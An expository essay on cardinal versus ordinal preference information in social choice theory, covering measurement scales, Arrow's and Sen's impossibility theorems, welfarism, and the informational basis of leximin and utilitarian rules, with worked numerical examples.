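# Cardinal and Ordinal Information in Social Choice: When Strength of Preference Can Be Added Up Across People

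## What a ranking records and what it leaves out

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. It is applied to elections, public spending and, more recently, the training of AI systems on many people's judgements. Most of its methods start from ordinal information, which is the order in which each person ranks the options. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee and someone whom coffee makes ill give the same ranking, with tea first. Cardinal information would tell them apart. It consists of numbers whose differences can be compared, so that one gap between two options can count as twice another.

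A group that ignores strength of preference will sometimes choose an option that helps two people slightly and harms a third badly. A group that takes it into account needs somebody to judge how strong one person's preference is compared with another's, and numbers that each person writes down on a private scale are not enough for this. Many twentieth-century economists thought such a judgment was impossible. Others worked out which comparisons between people a group would need, and for what purposes.

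### Scales and what one may do to them

An option is anything a group can choose, such as a candidate, a policy, or an AI system's response. A ranking lists the options from best to worst for one person, possibly with ties. It compares every pair of options, and it is consistent, so a person who ranks x above y and y above z also ranks x above z. A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for options the person likes better. Every utility function yields a ranking, but many utility functions yield the same one. The numbers add information to the ranking only if the spacing between them is meaningful.

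Psychologists faced a similar problem. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether it was possible to measure human sensation, and its members argued for seven years without agreeing. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, attributed the deadlock to the word "measurement" and proposed classifying scales by which changes to their numbers preserve the information they carry. These changes are called admissible transformations, and a scale that allows more of them carries less information.

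On an ordinal scale, any change to the numbers that preserves their order is allowed. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. If three minerals have hardness 1, 2 and 3, the labels 1, 50 and 51 record the same order, and the size of the jump from 1 to 50 has no meaning.

Cardinal information about preferences is information on an interval scale. Such a scale allows only changes of the form u′ = a + bu, with b greater than zero, which can move the zero point and change the size of the unit. For example, we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. A rise from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice a rise from 10 to 20. In Fahrenheit, these are rises of 36 degrees (68 to 104) and 18 degrees (50 to 68), so the first is still twice the second. The ratio stays the same because a cancels out when we subtract one temperature from another, and b cancels out when we divide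 one difference by another. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

A ratio scale also has a fixed zero, so the only admissible change is multiplication by a positive constant. Length and absolute temperature are measured on ratio scales. In absolute temperature, 20 degrees Celsius is about 3.5 per cent higher than 10 degrees.

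Stevens pointed out that the median item in a list stays the median under any order-preserving change, while an item at the mean is sure to stay there only if the change has the interval form. Averages of ordinal numbers are therefore wrong to the extent that the true intervals are unequal, though Stevens admitted that psychologists often got fruitful results from them. The same problem affects a sum of utilities, which is an average multiplied by the number of people. Summing utilities also raises a difficulty Stevens did not have to face, because the numbers come from different people's minds.

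### Gaps and levels across people

Two rooms each have a thermometer with evenly spaced degrees, but the size of a degree and the position of zero are unknown on both. An observer can use either thermometer to tell whether its room warmed up more in the morning or in the afternoon, but cannot use the two together to tell which room warmed up more. If the degrees are known to be the same size, the observer can compare the rises but still cannot tell which room is hotter. Someone who puts a hand into each room can tell which is hotter, but not by how much.

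The same is true of utilities. Unit comparability lets us say whether Ann's gap between two options is larger than Ben's, and level comparability lets us say whether Ann is better off than Ben. The philosopher Christian List defines both precisely in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (2002). A unit comparison fixes the ratio of one person's gain or loss to another's, and a level comparison states that person i in state x is at least as well off as person j in state y. Such a statement is meaningful only if it still holds after every admissible transformation, meaning every harmless change to the whole set of people's numbers at once. The table gives the main cases.

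| What one assumes about the numbers | Harmless changes | Can one compare gaps across people? | Can one compare levels across people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | Any order-preserving change, a different one for each person | No | No |
| Private cardinal scales | a + bu, with a different a and b for each person | No | No |
| Unit comparability | a + bu, with a different a for each person and the same b for all | Yes | No |
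| Level comparability on an ordinal scale | One order-preserving change, the same for all | No | Yes |
| Both, on a cardinal scale | a + bu, with the same a and b for all | Yes | Yes |

Private cardinal scales record more about each person than rankings do, but both rows of the table have "no" in both columns. List also describes a less familiar kind of comparison, which uses a zero line that means the same for everyone, such as the line between pleasure and pain, to tell who is above it and who is below.

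### Ann, Ben and Cat

Three people have to choose among options x, y and z. Their utilities are as follows.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Cat | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Sum | 16 | 22 | 13 |

Ann ranks three options x, y, z; Ben ranks them y, z, x; and Cat ranks them z, x, y. Majorities of two to one prefer x to y (Ann and Cat), y to z (Ann and Ben), and z to x (Ben and Cat). These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option the group picks, there is another that two of the three people prefer. This is the paradox of voting, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014).

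Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda favoured a different method. The Borda rule gives an option one point for every other option it beats in each person's ranking, then adds up the points. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Here every option comes first once, second once and last once, so each gets 3 points. The rankings are so evenly balanced that any rule that treats all people equally and all options equally must declare a tie.

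The utilitarian rule ranks options by the sum of people's utilities. It picks y, which has a total of 22. Ann and Cat prefer x to y, but only by 1 and 3, while Ben prefers y to x by 10. The Borda rule also ranks options by a sum, but it treats everyone's utilities as 2, 1 and 0. This replaces the distances that a ranking leaves out with equal steps, which are the same size for everyone.

If the numbers are only shorthand for rankings, the group doesn't have the information needed to support the result for y. Lowering Ann's utility for y from 9 to 2 doesn't change her ranking, but the sums become 16, 15 and 13, and x has the highest.

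Suppose instead that each person's numbers form an interval scale, so that Ann's 9 has to stay close to her 10. Multiply all of Cat's numbers by 4. This preserves her ranking and the ratio between her gaps, so she still cares four-thirds as much about the step from x to z as about the step from y to x. Yet the sums for x, y and z are now 34, 31 and 43, which moves z from last to first and y from first to last. Option y has the largest sum when the multiplier is below 16/7, or about 2.3, and z has the largest sum when it is above. A group that wants to add up these utilities must therefore know whether the exchange rate between Cat's units and the others' is above or below 16/7, which it can't learn from Cat's own numbers.

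A change of level causes a different problem. If we subtract 5 from each of Cat's original numbers, all the sums fall by 5 and y still has the largest. But the change matters to a group that wants the option under which its worst-off member does best. With the original numbers this is y, where the lowest utility is 3. After the subtraction, Cat's utility under y is −2, and the best option for the worst-off person is z.

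| Cat's utilities for x, y, z | Sums for x, y, z | Largest sum | Lowest utility under x, y, z | Best for the worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 10 | 16, 22, 13 | y | 0, 3, 1 | y |
| 24, 12, 40 (times 4) | 34, 31, 43 | z | 0, 9, 1 | y |
| 1, −2, 5 (minus 5) | 11, 17, 8 | y | 0, −2, 1 | z |

So the utilitarian rule needs comparable units and can do without comparable levels. A concern for the worst-off person needs comparable levels.

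### Why economists stopped comparing utilities

The utilitarian rule is named after the philosophy of Jeremy Bentham and his followers, who wanted to build the good of society out of the good of individuals. Adding up people's satisfactions was a natural way to do this. Economists dropped the practice because of two developments.

Economists who studied demand found that they could explain what a consumer buys from an indifference map, which shows which bundles of goods the consumer likes equally well and which the consumer prefers to others. Changing the utility numbers without changing their order leaves the best affordable bundle the same. As long as the consumer chooses among certain outcomes, the purchases are the same whether the preference is mild or intense, so a theory of purchases can leave intensity out.

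The other was an argument about evidence. The British economist Lionel Robbins pointed out that introspection gives nobody access to another mind. "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people," he wrote in 1932, in a passage that List quotes as the classic source of the orthodox view. Robbins was more moderate than his reputation suggests. In the preface to the second edition of the same book (Robbins 1932), he said he had no objection to aggregates such as national income, so long as economists remembered that the assumptions behind them were conventions, not findings. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 comment (Robbins 1997), he called the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender".

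His argument also proves less than many readers thought. List grants that no observation can settle how one person's utility compares with another's, but he argues that this does not show that comparison is impossible, because people may choose a scheme for comparing utilities on other grounds. For instance, they may give moral weight to certain states of affairs or tie utility to something observable.

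After Robbins, economists mostly looked for ways to manage without comparing strength of preference across people. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 paper that first presented his theorem, the American economist Kenneth Arrow noted that his colleagues had retreated to the weak standard of finding states in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In his example, abolishing a tax on a single commodity can leave everyone better off if income is redistributed in the right way. But many different redistributions would do that, each better for some people than for others, and the weak standard gives no reason to choose one over another. Nicholas Kaldor had suggested that a society should move from y to x whenever the gains would be large enough to compensate every loser, even if nobody pays the compensation. Tibor Scitovsky then showed that this test can favour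 x over y and y over x at the same time.

Arrow therefore began from rankings. He assumed that utility is "not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics", and in his 1951 book he added that it seemed to make no sense to sum utilities across individuals. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, his point holds even if preferences have measurable strengths, because nobody can say how much more strongly one person must prefer x to make up for someone else's preference for y, so a group has no use for the measurements. Arrow softened his view late in life. In a 2012 interview he allowed that voters who call options good or bad, rather than only ranking them, contribute something that his theorem leaves out.

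### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked which rules could take any set of individual rankings and return a ranking for the group. Earlier writers had looked for faults in particular voting methods. Arrow instead started with conditions that a reasonable rule ought to meet. The modern version has five conditions.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of rankings that people might hold. Three options allow 13 rankings, counting ties, so for three people there are 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations.
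- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose every strict preference becomes the group's, whatever the others want.
- Independence: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x and y.

The 1950 paper used two conditions instead of weak Pareto. An option that rises in people's rankings must not fall in the group's ranking, and no group preference may be fixed in advance. Together with independence, these conditions imply weak Pareto, which later authors found simpler to state.

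Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. With only two options, majority voting meets them all. With three, it still satisfies independence but violates social ordering, as the circle among Ann, Ben and Cat shows. The Borda rule always returns a ranking, but it violates independence. Suppose Ann moves y from second place to last, so that her ranking becomes x, z, y. Everyone still has the same preference between x and y, but x keeps its 3 points while y drops to 2, so x now ranks above y instead of tying with it.

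Independence is the condition that bears most directly on strength of preference. If Ben ranks eight other options between y and x, that is rough evidence that the gap between them matters to him. The Borda rule uses this evidence, and independence forbids using it. Arrow defended the condition with an example that does not quite fit it. In his example, a candidate dies after the votes are in, and Arrow thought the choice among the survivors should surely not depend on what people thought of the dead man. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone's preferences there stay the same while the list of candidates shrinks, whereas independence concerns a fixed list and preferences that change. The political theorist Gerry Mackie has a stronger objection. In the American presidential election of 2000, independence would make the group's ranking of Bush and Gore ignore where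 voters placed Nader, even though he was on the ballot and relevant. A better argument for the condition than Arrow's is that rules without it tend to invite tactical voting, since a voter can help a favourite by ranking its main rival last.

Arrow called his conditions value judgements and accepted that people might dispute them. He showed that no rule can be relied on to meet them for every combination of rankings. Group decisions can still work, since majority voting produces no cycle for many combinations.

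Arrow's theorem does not apply to the utilitarian rule, because the rule takes utilities as its input and Arrow allowed only rankings. Given utilities that are comparable across people, the rule always returns a ranking, respects unanimity, has no dictator, and compares x with y without using anyone's utility for z. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that letting people submit cardinal utilities is not enough to escape Arrow's result if one person's scale cannot be compared with another's.

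## Why distances on each person's own scale are not enough

Arrow's framework cannot take utility numbers as input, so Sen used a broader kind of rule, the social welfare functional, to find out whether they help. It takes a profile, which is a list of one utility function per person, and returns a ranking for the group. Examples include the utilitarian rule and the rule that ranks options by the utility of the worst-off person.

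A functional should use only the part of the numbers that carries information. Sen's test requires the group's ranking to stay the same under any change to the profile that preserves that information. If the numbers are only shorthand for rankings, a functional that passes is one of Arrow's rules in another notation. Private cardinal scales allow fewer such changes, only u′ = a + bu, with a and b > 0 chosen separately for each person. This makes the test easier to pass, but it doesn't guarantee that some reasonable functional passes it.

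Sen proved that, with three or more options, any functional that accepts every profile, passes the test for private cardinal scales, and satisfies weak Pareto and independence has a dictator. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) quotes his remark that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons".

### Independence and the welfarism theorem

When the inputs are numbers, independence can take a milder form than Arrow's. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) defines this form as requiring the group to rank x and y the same way in two profiles if each person's utilities for x and y are the same in both. Arrow's version requires the same group ranking whenever each person ranks x and y the same way in both profiles, even if their utilities differ. The utilitarian rule violates Arrow's version, since lowering Ann's utility for y from 9 to 2 reverses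 the group's ranking of x and y without changing hers. It satisfies the milder version, which allows this reversal because Ann's utility for y has changed.

The milder version still has a strong consequence when combined with Pareto indifference, which requires the group to rank two options as equal if each person has the same utility under both. By the welfarism theorem, a functional that accepts every profile over at least three options satisfies independence and Pareto indifference exactly when all its results follow from one fixed ranking of utility vectors, the lists of everyone's utilities under each option. Suppose option x gives Ann, Ben and Cat the vector (10, 0, 6), and y gives them (9, 10, 3). If the group prefers y, it must prefer any option with the second vector to any option with the first, whether the options are tax plans or restaurants.

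The proof links two profiles through a third. Suppose x and y have vectors u and v in the first profile, and two other options, z and w, have the same vectors in the second. The functional is defined for every profile, including a third in which x and z both have vector u, and y and w both have vector v. By independence, the group ranks x and y there as it did in the first profile, and z and w as it did in the second. By Pareto indifference, x ties with z and y ties with w. The group must therefore rank x against y in the first profile as it ranks z against w in the second. If the two pairs share an option, a longer chain of such steps gives the same result. Hammond (1996), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, credits the theorem to Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977) and to Sen (1977).

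Under the theorem, a right or a liberty can count only through its effect on someone's well-being. Blackorby and Bossert accept this, relying on Robert Goodin's argument that calling one option better than another when it is better for nobody would be an empty gesture. But the theorem does not determine which features of the vectors are meaningful, and very few are if everyone's scale is private.

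### Two numbers and two free parameters

In *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005) identify the step that reduces distances on each person's own scale to rankings. If one can choose both a and b, one can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order.

Ben's utilities are 0 for x and 10 for y. Suppose a different Ben had utilities of 3 and 4. Setting b = 0.1 and a = 3 turns the first pair into the second, since 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 3 and 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4. For any person who prefers one of the two options, the formulas are

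b = (u′(y) − u′(x)) / (u(y) − u(x)) and a = u′(x) − b × u(x).

Both differences have the same sign, so b is positive. If the person is indifferent, both differences are zero, so we can set b = 1 and shift the numbers by a.

Now take any two profiles in which everyone orders x and y the same way.

1. For each person, choose the a and b that turn their two numbers in the first profile into their two numbers in the second.
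2. Apply these changes to the whole first profile. They are harmless on private cardinal scales, so the group's ranking stays the same.
3. The changed profile and the second profile now have identical numbers for x and y, though their numbers for other options may differ. By independence, the group ranks x and y the same way in both.

The group therefore ranks x and y the same way in the two original profiles. These profiles only had to match in how each person orders x and y, so the functional satisfies Arrow's version of independence. The same argument works for every pair of options, so the group's whole ranking depends only on people's rankings. It then follows from Arrow's theorem that there is a dictator.

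The table adds Ben's utility for z.

| | x | y | z | Step from x to y, as a share of his range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 | All of it |
| Ben after the change 3 + 0.1u | 3 | 4 | 3.2 | All of it |
| A different Ben | 3 | 4 | −96 | One hundredth |

The first two rows describe the same person on different scales. In the third row, Ben cares little about x versus y compared with how much he wants to avoid z. His private scale shows this, but independence means the group can't use z to decide between x and y, so it must treat all three rows alike. A distance on a private scale is meaningful only when compared with another distance on the same scale, and two options give only one distance.

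The proof needs both parameters to be free. Baccelli points out that it fails on a ratio scale, where zero is fixed and only b can vary. Someone with utilities of 2 and 6 then likes the second option three times as much in any unit, so no rescaling can turn these numbers into 5 and 6. If all utilities are positive, a group can rank options by multiplying people's utilities together. Multiplying Cat's numbers by 4 makes every product four times as large, which does not change the ranking. This rule satisfies independence and weak Pareto and has no dictator, but it requires a definition of zero utility for each person.

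Sen's theorem also depends on the test for harmless changes. Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, do not use that test. They represent each person's preferences among gambles by probability-weighted averages of that person's utilities, and they assume that the group has utilities of this kind too. Their independence condition is stronger than Sen's, because the group's utility for x may depend only on people's utilities for x. Together with Pareto indifference, it makes the group's utility a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. None of their conditions mentions comparisons between people, but the formula adds Ann's number to Cat's as they stand, so the units must already be settled.

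### Three options at a time

An independence condition suited to cardinal preferences has to cover at least three options at once, since with two there is only an order. Such a condition could keep most of independence while letting in enough of the other options to give each distance something to be measured against. In 1977, Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler published an impossibility theorem for cardinal preferences, which the title of their paper presents as a proof of a conjecture by the American economist Paul Samuelson. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences*, a paper by Graciela Chichilnisky, cites the theorem.

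Suppose the group's ranking of any three options may depend only on people's cardinal preferences over those three. Ben's gap between z and y is 0.8 times his gap between x and y on every version of his scale, so the group may now use this ratio. When there are only three options in total, the new condition allows everything that the test for private scales allows.

With a fourth option w, the gain disappears. Two profiles can have each person ordering x and y the same way in both, even if the distances differ. We can then build a third profile that copies the first on x, y and z, and places w relative to x and y as in the second, using each person's a and b to make the numbers fit. On x, y and w, this profile matches the second apart from harmless changes in a and b. The group must therefore rank x and y the same way in all three profiles, so its ranking of x and y again depends only on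 how people order them. The ratio involving z can't influence the result, because the group could have reached the same result by looking at w instead.

### Whether a group has to compare people

Arrow summed up his theorem in 1951 by saying that without comparisons of utility between people, no satisfactory rule would work for a wide range of preferences. By the 1970s many theorists were arguing that one must either compare utilities or accept a dictator. They used this argument against a function that Samuelson and Abram Bergson had proposed for welfare economics, which ranks whole allocations of goods and uses no information about individuals except their indifference curves.

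Samuelson objected that his function concerned one set of preferences at a time, while Arrow's independence compares different sets. Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and separately Robert Parks, answered in 1976 with theorems about a single set of preferences. They replaced independence with neutrality, which requires that if everyone ranks x and y the same way they rank z and w, the group must too. Samuelson called this assumption "gratuitous". With two people, it comes close to assuming a dictator. The group must either side with the same person in every disagreement, however much the other stands to lose, or declare every disagreement a tie. It can't always declare a tie, because if Ann prefers both c and d to x, Ben prefers x to both, and they agree that c is better than d, then c and d cannot both tie with x.

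Fleurbaey and Mongin agree with Samuelson's conclusion, though not with all his reasons, and they make precise an example he only sketched, a rule for scoring allocations of goods. For each person, the rule finds the fraction of all the goods that they would like exactly as much as what they receive. The allocation's score is the smallest of these fractions. If Ann would be equally happy with 40 per cent of everything and Ben with 30 per cent, the score is 0.3. Finding the fractions requires only each person's ranking of bundles of goods. The rule respects unanimity, treats everyone alike and has no dictator. It violates independence, because it uses people's preferences about bundles, such as 30 per cent of everything, that nobody may receive in either of the two allocations being compared.

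Examples like this changed the usual reading of Arrow's theorem. In Fleurbaey and Mongin's version, one can blame the impossibility either on the lack of utility comparisons or on independence. Specialists disagree about which to change. In 2004, Blackorby and Bossert considered richer information about utility the most promising way out, while Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond suggested that dropping independence might be. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) goes further and calls it an unfortunate idea to impose independence on ethical judgements at all.

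Baccelli thinks these are not two separate ways out. He accepts that a group can choose without comparing utility levels or utility gaps between people. The Borda rule does this, as does relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. Both drop independence and keep Arrow's other conditions, but both still compare people in some respect. Relative utilitarianism compares shares of each person's range. Ann's step from x to y covers a ninth of her range, while Ben's covers all of his, and rescaling either person's utilities doesn't change these shares. The Borda rule compares how many options each person ranks below a given one. Independence rules out such comparisons because they depend on options outside the pair. In 1967 Arrow similarly wrote that irrelevant alternatives might be useful because they could allow comparisons between people.

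Baccelli also gives a formal argument. Suppose a rule converts everyone's utilities into a standard score, such as Borda points or shares of the range, and ranks x and y for the group using only their scores. If the rule can't compare one person's scores with another's, it can use only the order of each person's two scores, which is that person's ranking of x and y. The rule then satisfies Arrow's independence condition, and his impossibility result applies again. A rule of this kind can avoid that result only by comparing scores across people. Baccelli concludes that a group must compare either people's welfare or something else about them.

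Fleurbaey and Hammond had already doubted that this weaker claim was very profound, since even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli replies that comparing people's names is not measurement, and that non-dictatorship excludes it anyway. I think he is right that the claim has content, but it helps less with comparing strength of preference than it may seem. We can compare a share of Ann's range with a share of Ben's arithmetically, but whether the two shares matter equally is a further judgement that we can't make from their private scales.

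## What each kind of comparison between people makes possible

Suppose three people have to divide a cake, and each wants as large a piece as possible. They can choose among three divisions: 10, 45 and 45 per cent; 20, 40 and 40; or 30, 35 and 35. The first person gets the smallest piece every time. The Borda rule gives the divisions 4, 3 and 2 points, so the most unequal one wins. Majority voting also selects it, since two of the three people prefer it. Neither rule takes into account that the first person has the least, because rankings don't record this. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (D'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) uses an example of this kind to argue that a rule can be a decent way to vote but a bad way to judge whether an outcome is fair.

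If a group can tell who is worst off, it can choose the third division for that person's sake. If it can compare one person's gains with another's losses, it can add them up, and the result depends on how much someone who already has a lot gains from a larger piece. When utility equals the percentage received, all three divisions total 100. When utility is the square root of the percentage, the totals are 16.6, 17.1 and 17.3, so the most equal division ranks first.

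### Seven assumptions about the numbers

The theorems on this subject use Sen's test for harmless changes and assume the conditions of the welfarism theorem, so the group ranks lists of utilities. Most also assume anonymity, which means that swapping utilities between people makes no difference, so (2, 0) is as good as (0, 2).

Blackorby and Bossert cover six of the seven assumptions in the table. The other, units only, comes from d'Aspremont and Gevers's *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977). In the second column, b is always positive.

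| What one assumes | Harmless changes | What one can say about Ann and Ben | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | Any order-preserving change, a different one for each person | Nothing that compares them | Dictatorship |
| Private cardinal scales | a + bu, with a different a and b for each person | Nothing that compares them | Dictatorship |
| Levels only | One order-preserving change, the same for all | Ann is better off than Ben | Rule by one position; leximin |
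| Units only | a + bu, with a different a for each person and the same b | Ann gains twice as much as Ben loses | Utilitarian rule |
| Levels and units | a + bu, with the same a and b for all | Both of the above | Utilitarian rule; rule by one position; leximin; sums weighted by rank |
| Common zero with ratios | bu, with the same b for all | Ann is twice as far above zero as Ben | The same, plus sums of powers |
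| Fixed differences | a + u, with the same a for all | Ann is 3 units better off than Ben | The same as for levels and units, plus sums of exponentials |

Rule by one position ranks options by the utility of whoever occupies a chosen place in the order from worst-off to best-off. Leximin compares options by the utility of the worst-off person first and breaks ties by the next worst-off. Dictatorship passes the test in every row, but anonymity excludes it.

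The last two rows both extend levels and units, but neither contains the other, because one adds only a fixed zero and the other adds only a fixed unit.

### When only levels are comparable

Level comparisons alone lead to extreme rules. Suppose two people have utilities (1, 4) under one option and (2, 3) under another. The second option is better for the worse-off person and worse for the other. Since only the order of the four numbers counts, 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be replaced by 1, 1.01, 3 and 1,000 without changing the group's preference. A group that prefers (2, 3) to (1, 4) must therefore also prefer (1.01, 3) to (1, 1,000), where the worse-off person gains 0.01 and the other loses 997. A group with the opposite preference must choose (0, 100) over (98, 99), because 0, 98, 99 and 100 are also in the same order.

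The group can't treat all such conflicts as ties either. If it did, (1, 4) would tie with both (2, 3) and (2.5, 3.5). Those two would then have to tie with each other, although both people are better off under the second. So the group must always side with the worse-off person or always with the better-off one.

Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem for groups of any size when only utility levels can be compared across people. It requires anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity, which means that tiny changes in utility never cause a sudden reversal in the group's ranking. The rules that meet these conditions are exactly those that rank options by the utility of whoever is in one fixed position, which can be the worst-off, the best-off, or one in between, such as the median.

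A rule that ranks options by the utility at one position ignores gains at every other position. In the example of Ann, Ben and Cat, the utilities in ascending order are 0, 6 and 10 under x, and 3, 9 and 10 under y. Ranking by the best-off position gives a tie, because the highest utility is 10 under both options. Strong Pareto prevents such ties by requiring the group to prefer an option whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. Leximin satisfies strong Pareto but is not continuous.

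In their 1977 paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers derive leximin from level comparisons, anonymity, strong Pareto and two further conditions, separability and minimal equity. Separability requires that the choice between two options not depend on the utility levels of people whose utility is the same under both. Minimal equity excludes leximin's mirror image, which gives priority to the best-off. They first prove that in conflicts between two people where one is worse off under both options, the worse-off person either always wins or always loses, and then use minimal equity to rule out the second case.

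An argument from Hammond extends this result to conflicts between one person and many. In a move from (1, 9, 9) to (2, 5, 5), for example, the worst-off person gains 1 and the other two lose 4 each.

1. The group prefers (1.5, 5, 9) to (1, 9, 9), because only the first two people are in conflict and the first is worse off.
2. It prefers (2, 5, 5) to (1.5, 5, 9), because now only the first and third are in conflict, and the first is again worse off.
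3. It must therefore prefer (2, 5, 5) to (1, 9, 9).

The same chain works with a million people on the losing side, if the first person's gain is split into smaller steps. D'Aspremont and Gevers describe this as extremism, and critics of leximin have long objected that it puts the slightest gain for the worst-off above any loss to others. But someone who adopts leximin because only levels are comparable can do little to moderate it, since a group can't give large losses more weight than small ones without knowing which losses are large.

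### When only units are comparable

When unit comparisons replace level comparisons, almost the same conditions lead to a different rule. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that independence, strong Pareto and anonymity then leave only the utilitarian rule. They adapted this result from the mathematician John Milnor's work on decisions under uncertainty, in which possible states of the world take the place of people.

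The proof is short for two people. Suppose one option has utilities (4, 1) and another has (2, 3), so both sums are 5. Each person's zero point is arbitrary, so we can subtract 2 from both of the first person's numbers and 1 from both of the second person's. The options become (2, 0) and (0, 2). Anonymity implies that these are equally good, so the original options were equally good too.

This works whenever two options have equal sums, because subtracting each person's lower number from both of that person's numbers leaves (d, 0) and (0, d) for some number d, or (0, 0) for both options. If the sums differ, adding strong Pareto shows that the option with the larger sum is better. For example, (5, 1) is better than (4, 1), which ties with (2, 3), so (5, 1) is better than (2, 3).

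With more people the same two moves have to be repeated. Here are two options for three people, each with a sum of 16.

| Step | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 0, 6 | 4, 7, 5 |
| Put each list in ascending order | 0, 6, 10 | 4, 5, 7 |
| Subtract 0, 5 and 7 | 0, 1, 3 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Put each list in ascending order | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 4 |
| Subtract 0, 0 and 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
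| Put each list in ascending order | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Anonymity permits the reordering, and the free choice of zero points permits the subtraction. After the first subtraction, nobody can tell who was well off to begin with. As d'Aspremont and Gevers point out, the information assumption itself therefore ensures that the utilitarian rule takes no account of how utility is distributed. The rule can still select equal incomes, or equal pieces of cake, if each extra unit is worth less to people who already have more.

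Without anonymity, the group may weight people differently, for example by counting Ann's gains twice. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, notes that the remaining rules all rank options by a weighted sum of utilities, though other considerations may break ties.

Roberts also finds that the theorem depends on more information than it seems to. In the example of Ann, Ben and Cat, Ben gains 10 from a move from x to y, while Cat loses 3 and Ann loses 1, so the gain is larger than the total loss of 4. If Cat and Ann lost 9 and 8 instead, the order of the three amounts would be the same, but the total loss of 17 would be larger than the gain. Someone who knows only which gaps are larger, and looks only at x and y, can't tell these cases apart. Roberts proves that under this restriction, with weak Pareto and no dictator, the only rule left gives equal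 weight to two people and no weight to anyone else. The rule works for two people because a conflict between them involves only one gain and one loss, so it's enough to know which is larger.

Other options can supply the missing sizes. Suppose Cat prefers some option w to x by as much as Ann loses in the move from x to y. Then Cat's utility for w is 7, and her gap between w and y is 4, which equals Cat's and Ann's combined losses. The group only has to judge whether Ben's gain is larger than this single gap. With enough such options, comparisons of gaps determine everyone's utilities, apart from the harmless changes.

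So the utilities for x and y contain information about w. Independence stops the group from consulting w once it has those utilities, but the group may need w to get them. Roberts remarks that few people understand this. This role of w also makes methods that satisfy independence less different from the Borda rule and relative utilitarianism, which explicitly use other options to put people on a common scale.

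### When both are comparable

The 1977 paper left open which rules, besides the utilitarian rule and leximin, satisfy the conditions those two share when a group can compare both levels and units. Deschamps and Gevers answered the question in 1978 with a theorem that Blackorby and Bossert report and find remarkable. With at least three people, any rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, minimal equity and separability is either leximin or weakly utilitarian. A weakly utilitarian rule ranks the option with the larger sum higher, but when sums are equal it may break the tie, for instance in favour of the worse-off.

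In the same year Eric Maskin replaced minimal equity with continuity and showed that only the utilitarian rule remains. Leximin fails continuity because it ranks (1, 5) above (1, 2) but below (1.001, 2), and any increase in the worst-off person's utility, however small, causes the same reversal. A requirement that looks technical therefore decides between two moral views. A supporter of leximin can answer that absolute priority for the worst-off implies this reversal, so the discontinuity alone is no argument against the rule.

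Separability matters at least as much. One compromise adds up utilities but counts the worst-off person three times. This rule, one of the table's rank-weighted sums, satisfies every condition in Maskin's theorem except separability. Suppose Ann and Ben have utilities of 4 and 4 under option p, and 2 and 7 under option q, while Cat's utility is the same under both.

| Cat's utility | Score of p | Score of q | The rule prefers |
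|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 | 3 × 0 + 2 + 7 = 9 | q |
| 10 | 3 × 4 + 4 + 10 = 26 | 3 × 2 + 7 + 10 = 23 | p |

The decision between Ann's interests and Ben's depends on how Cat is doing, although Cat has nothing at stake. D'Aspremont and Gevers think this would be unreasonable. But the compromise can be defended on the ground that when Cat is at zero, Ann is not the worst-off person, so someone who gives extra weight to the worst-off position has no reason to give it to her. Anyone who accepts this defence can reject separability, and leximin and the sum are then no longer the only options.

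### What the comparisons leave out about inequality

Roberts argues that even with both kinds of comparison, a group has few ways to take inequality into account. Adding the same constant to everyone's utility must leave the group's ranking unchanged, so no rule can treat a society in abject poverty differently from one with unlimited riches if the gaps between people are the same. The ranking must also stay the same when everyone's utility is multiplied by the same positive number, so a rule can't give more weight to reducing inequality as inequality grows.

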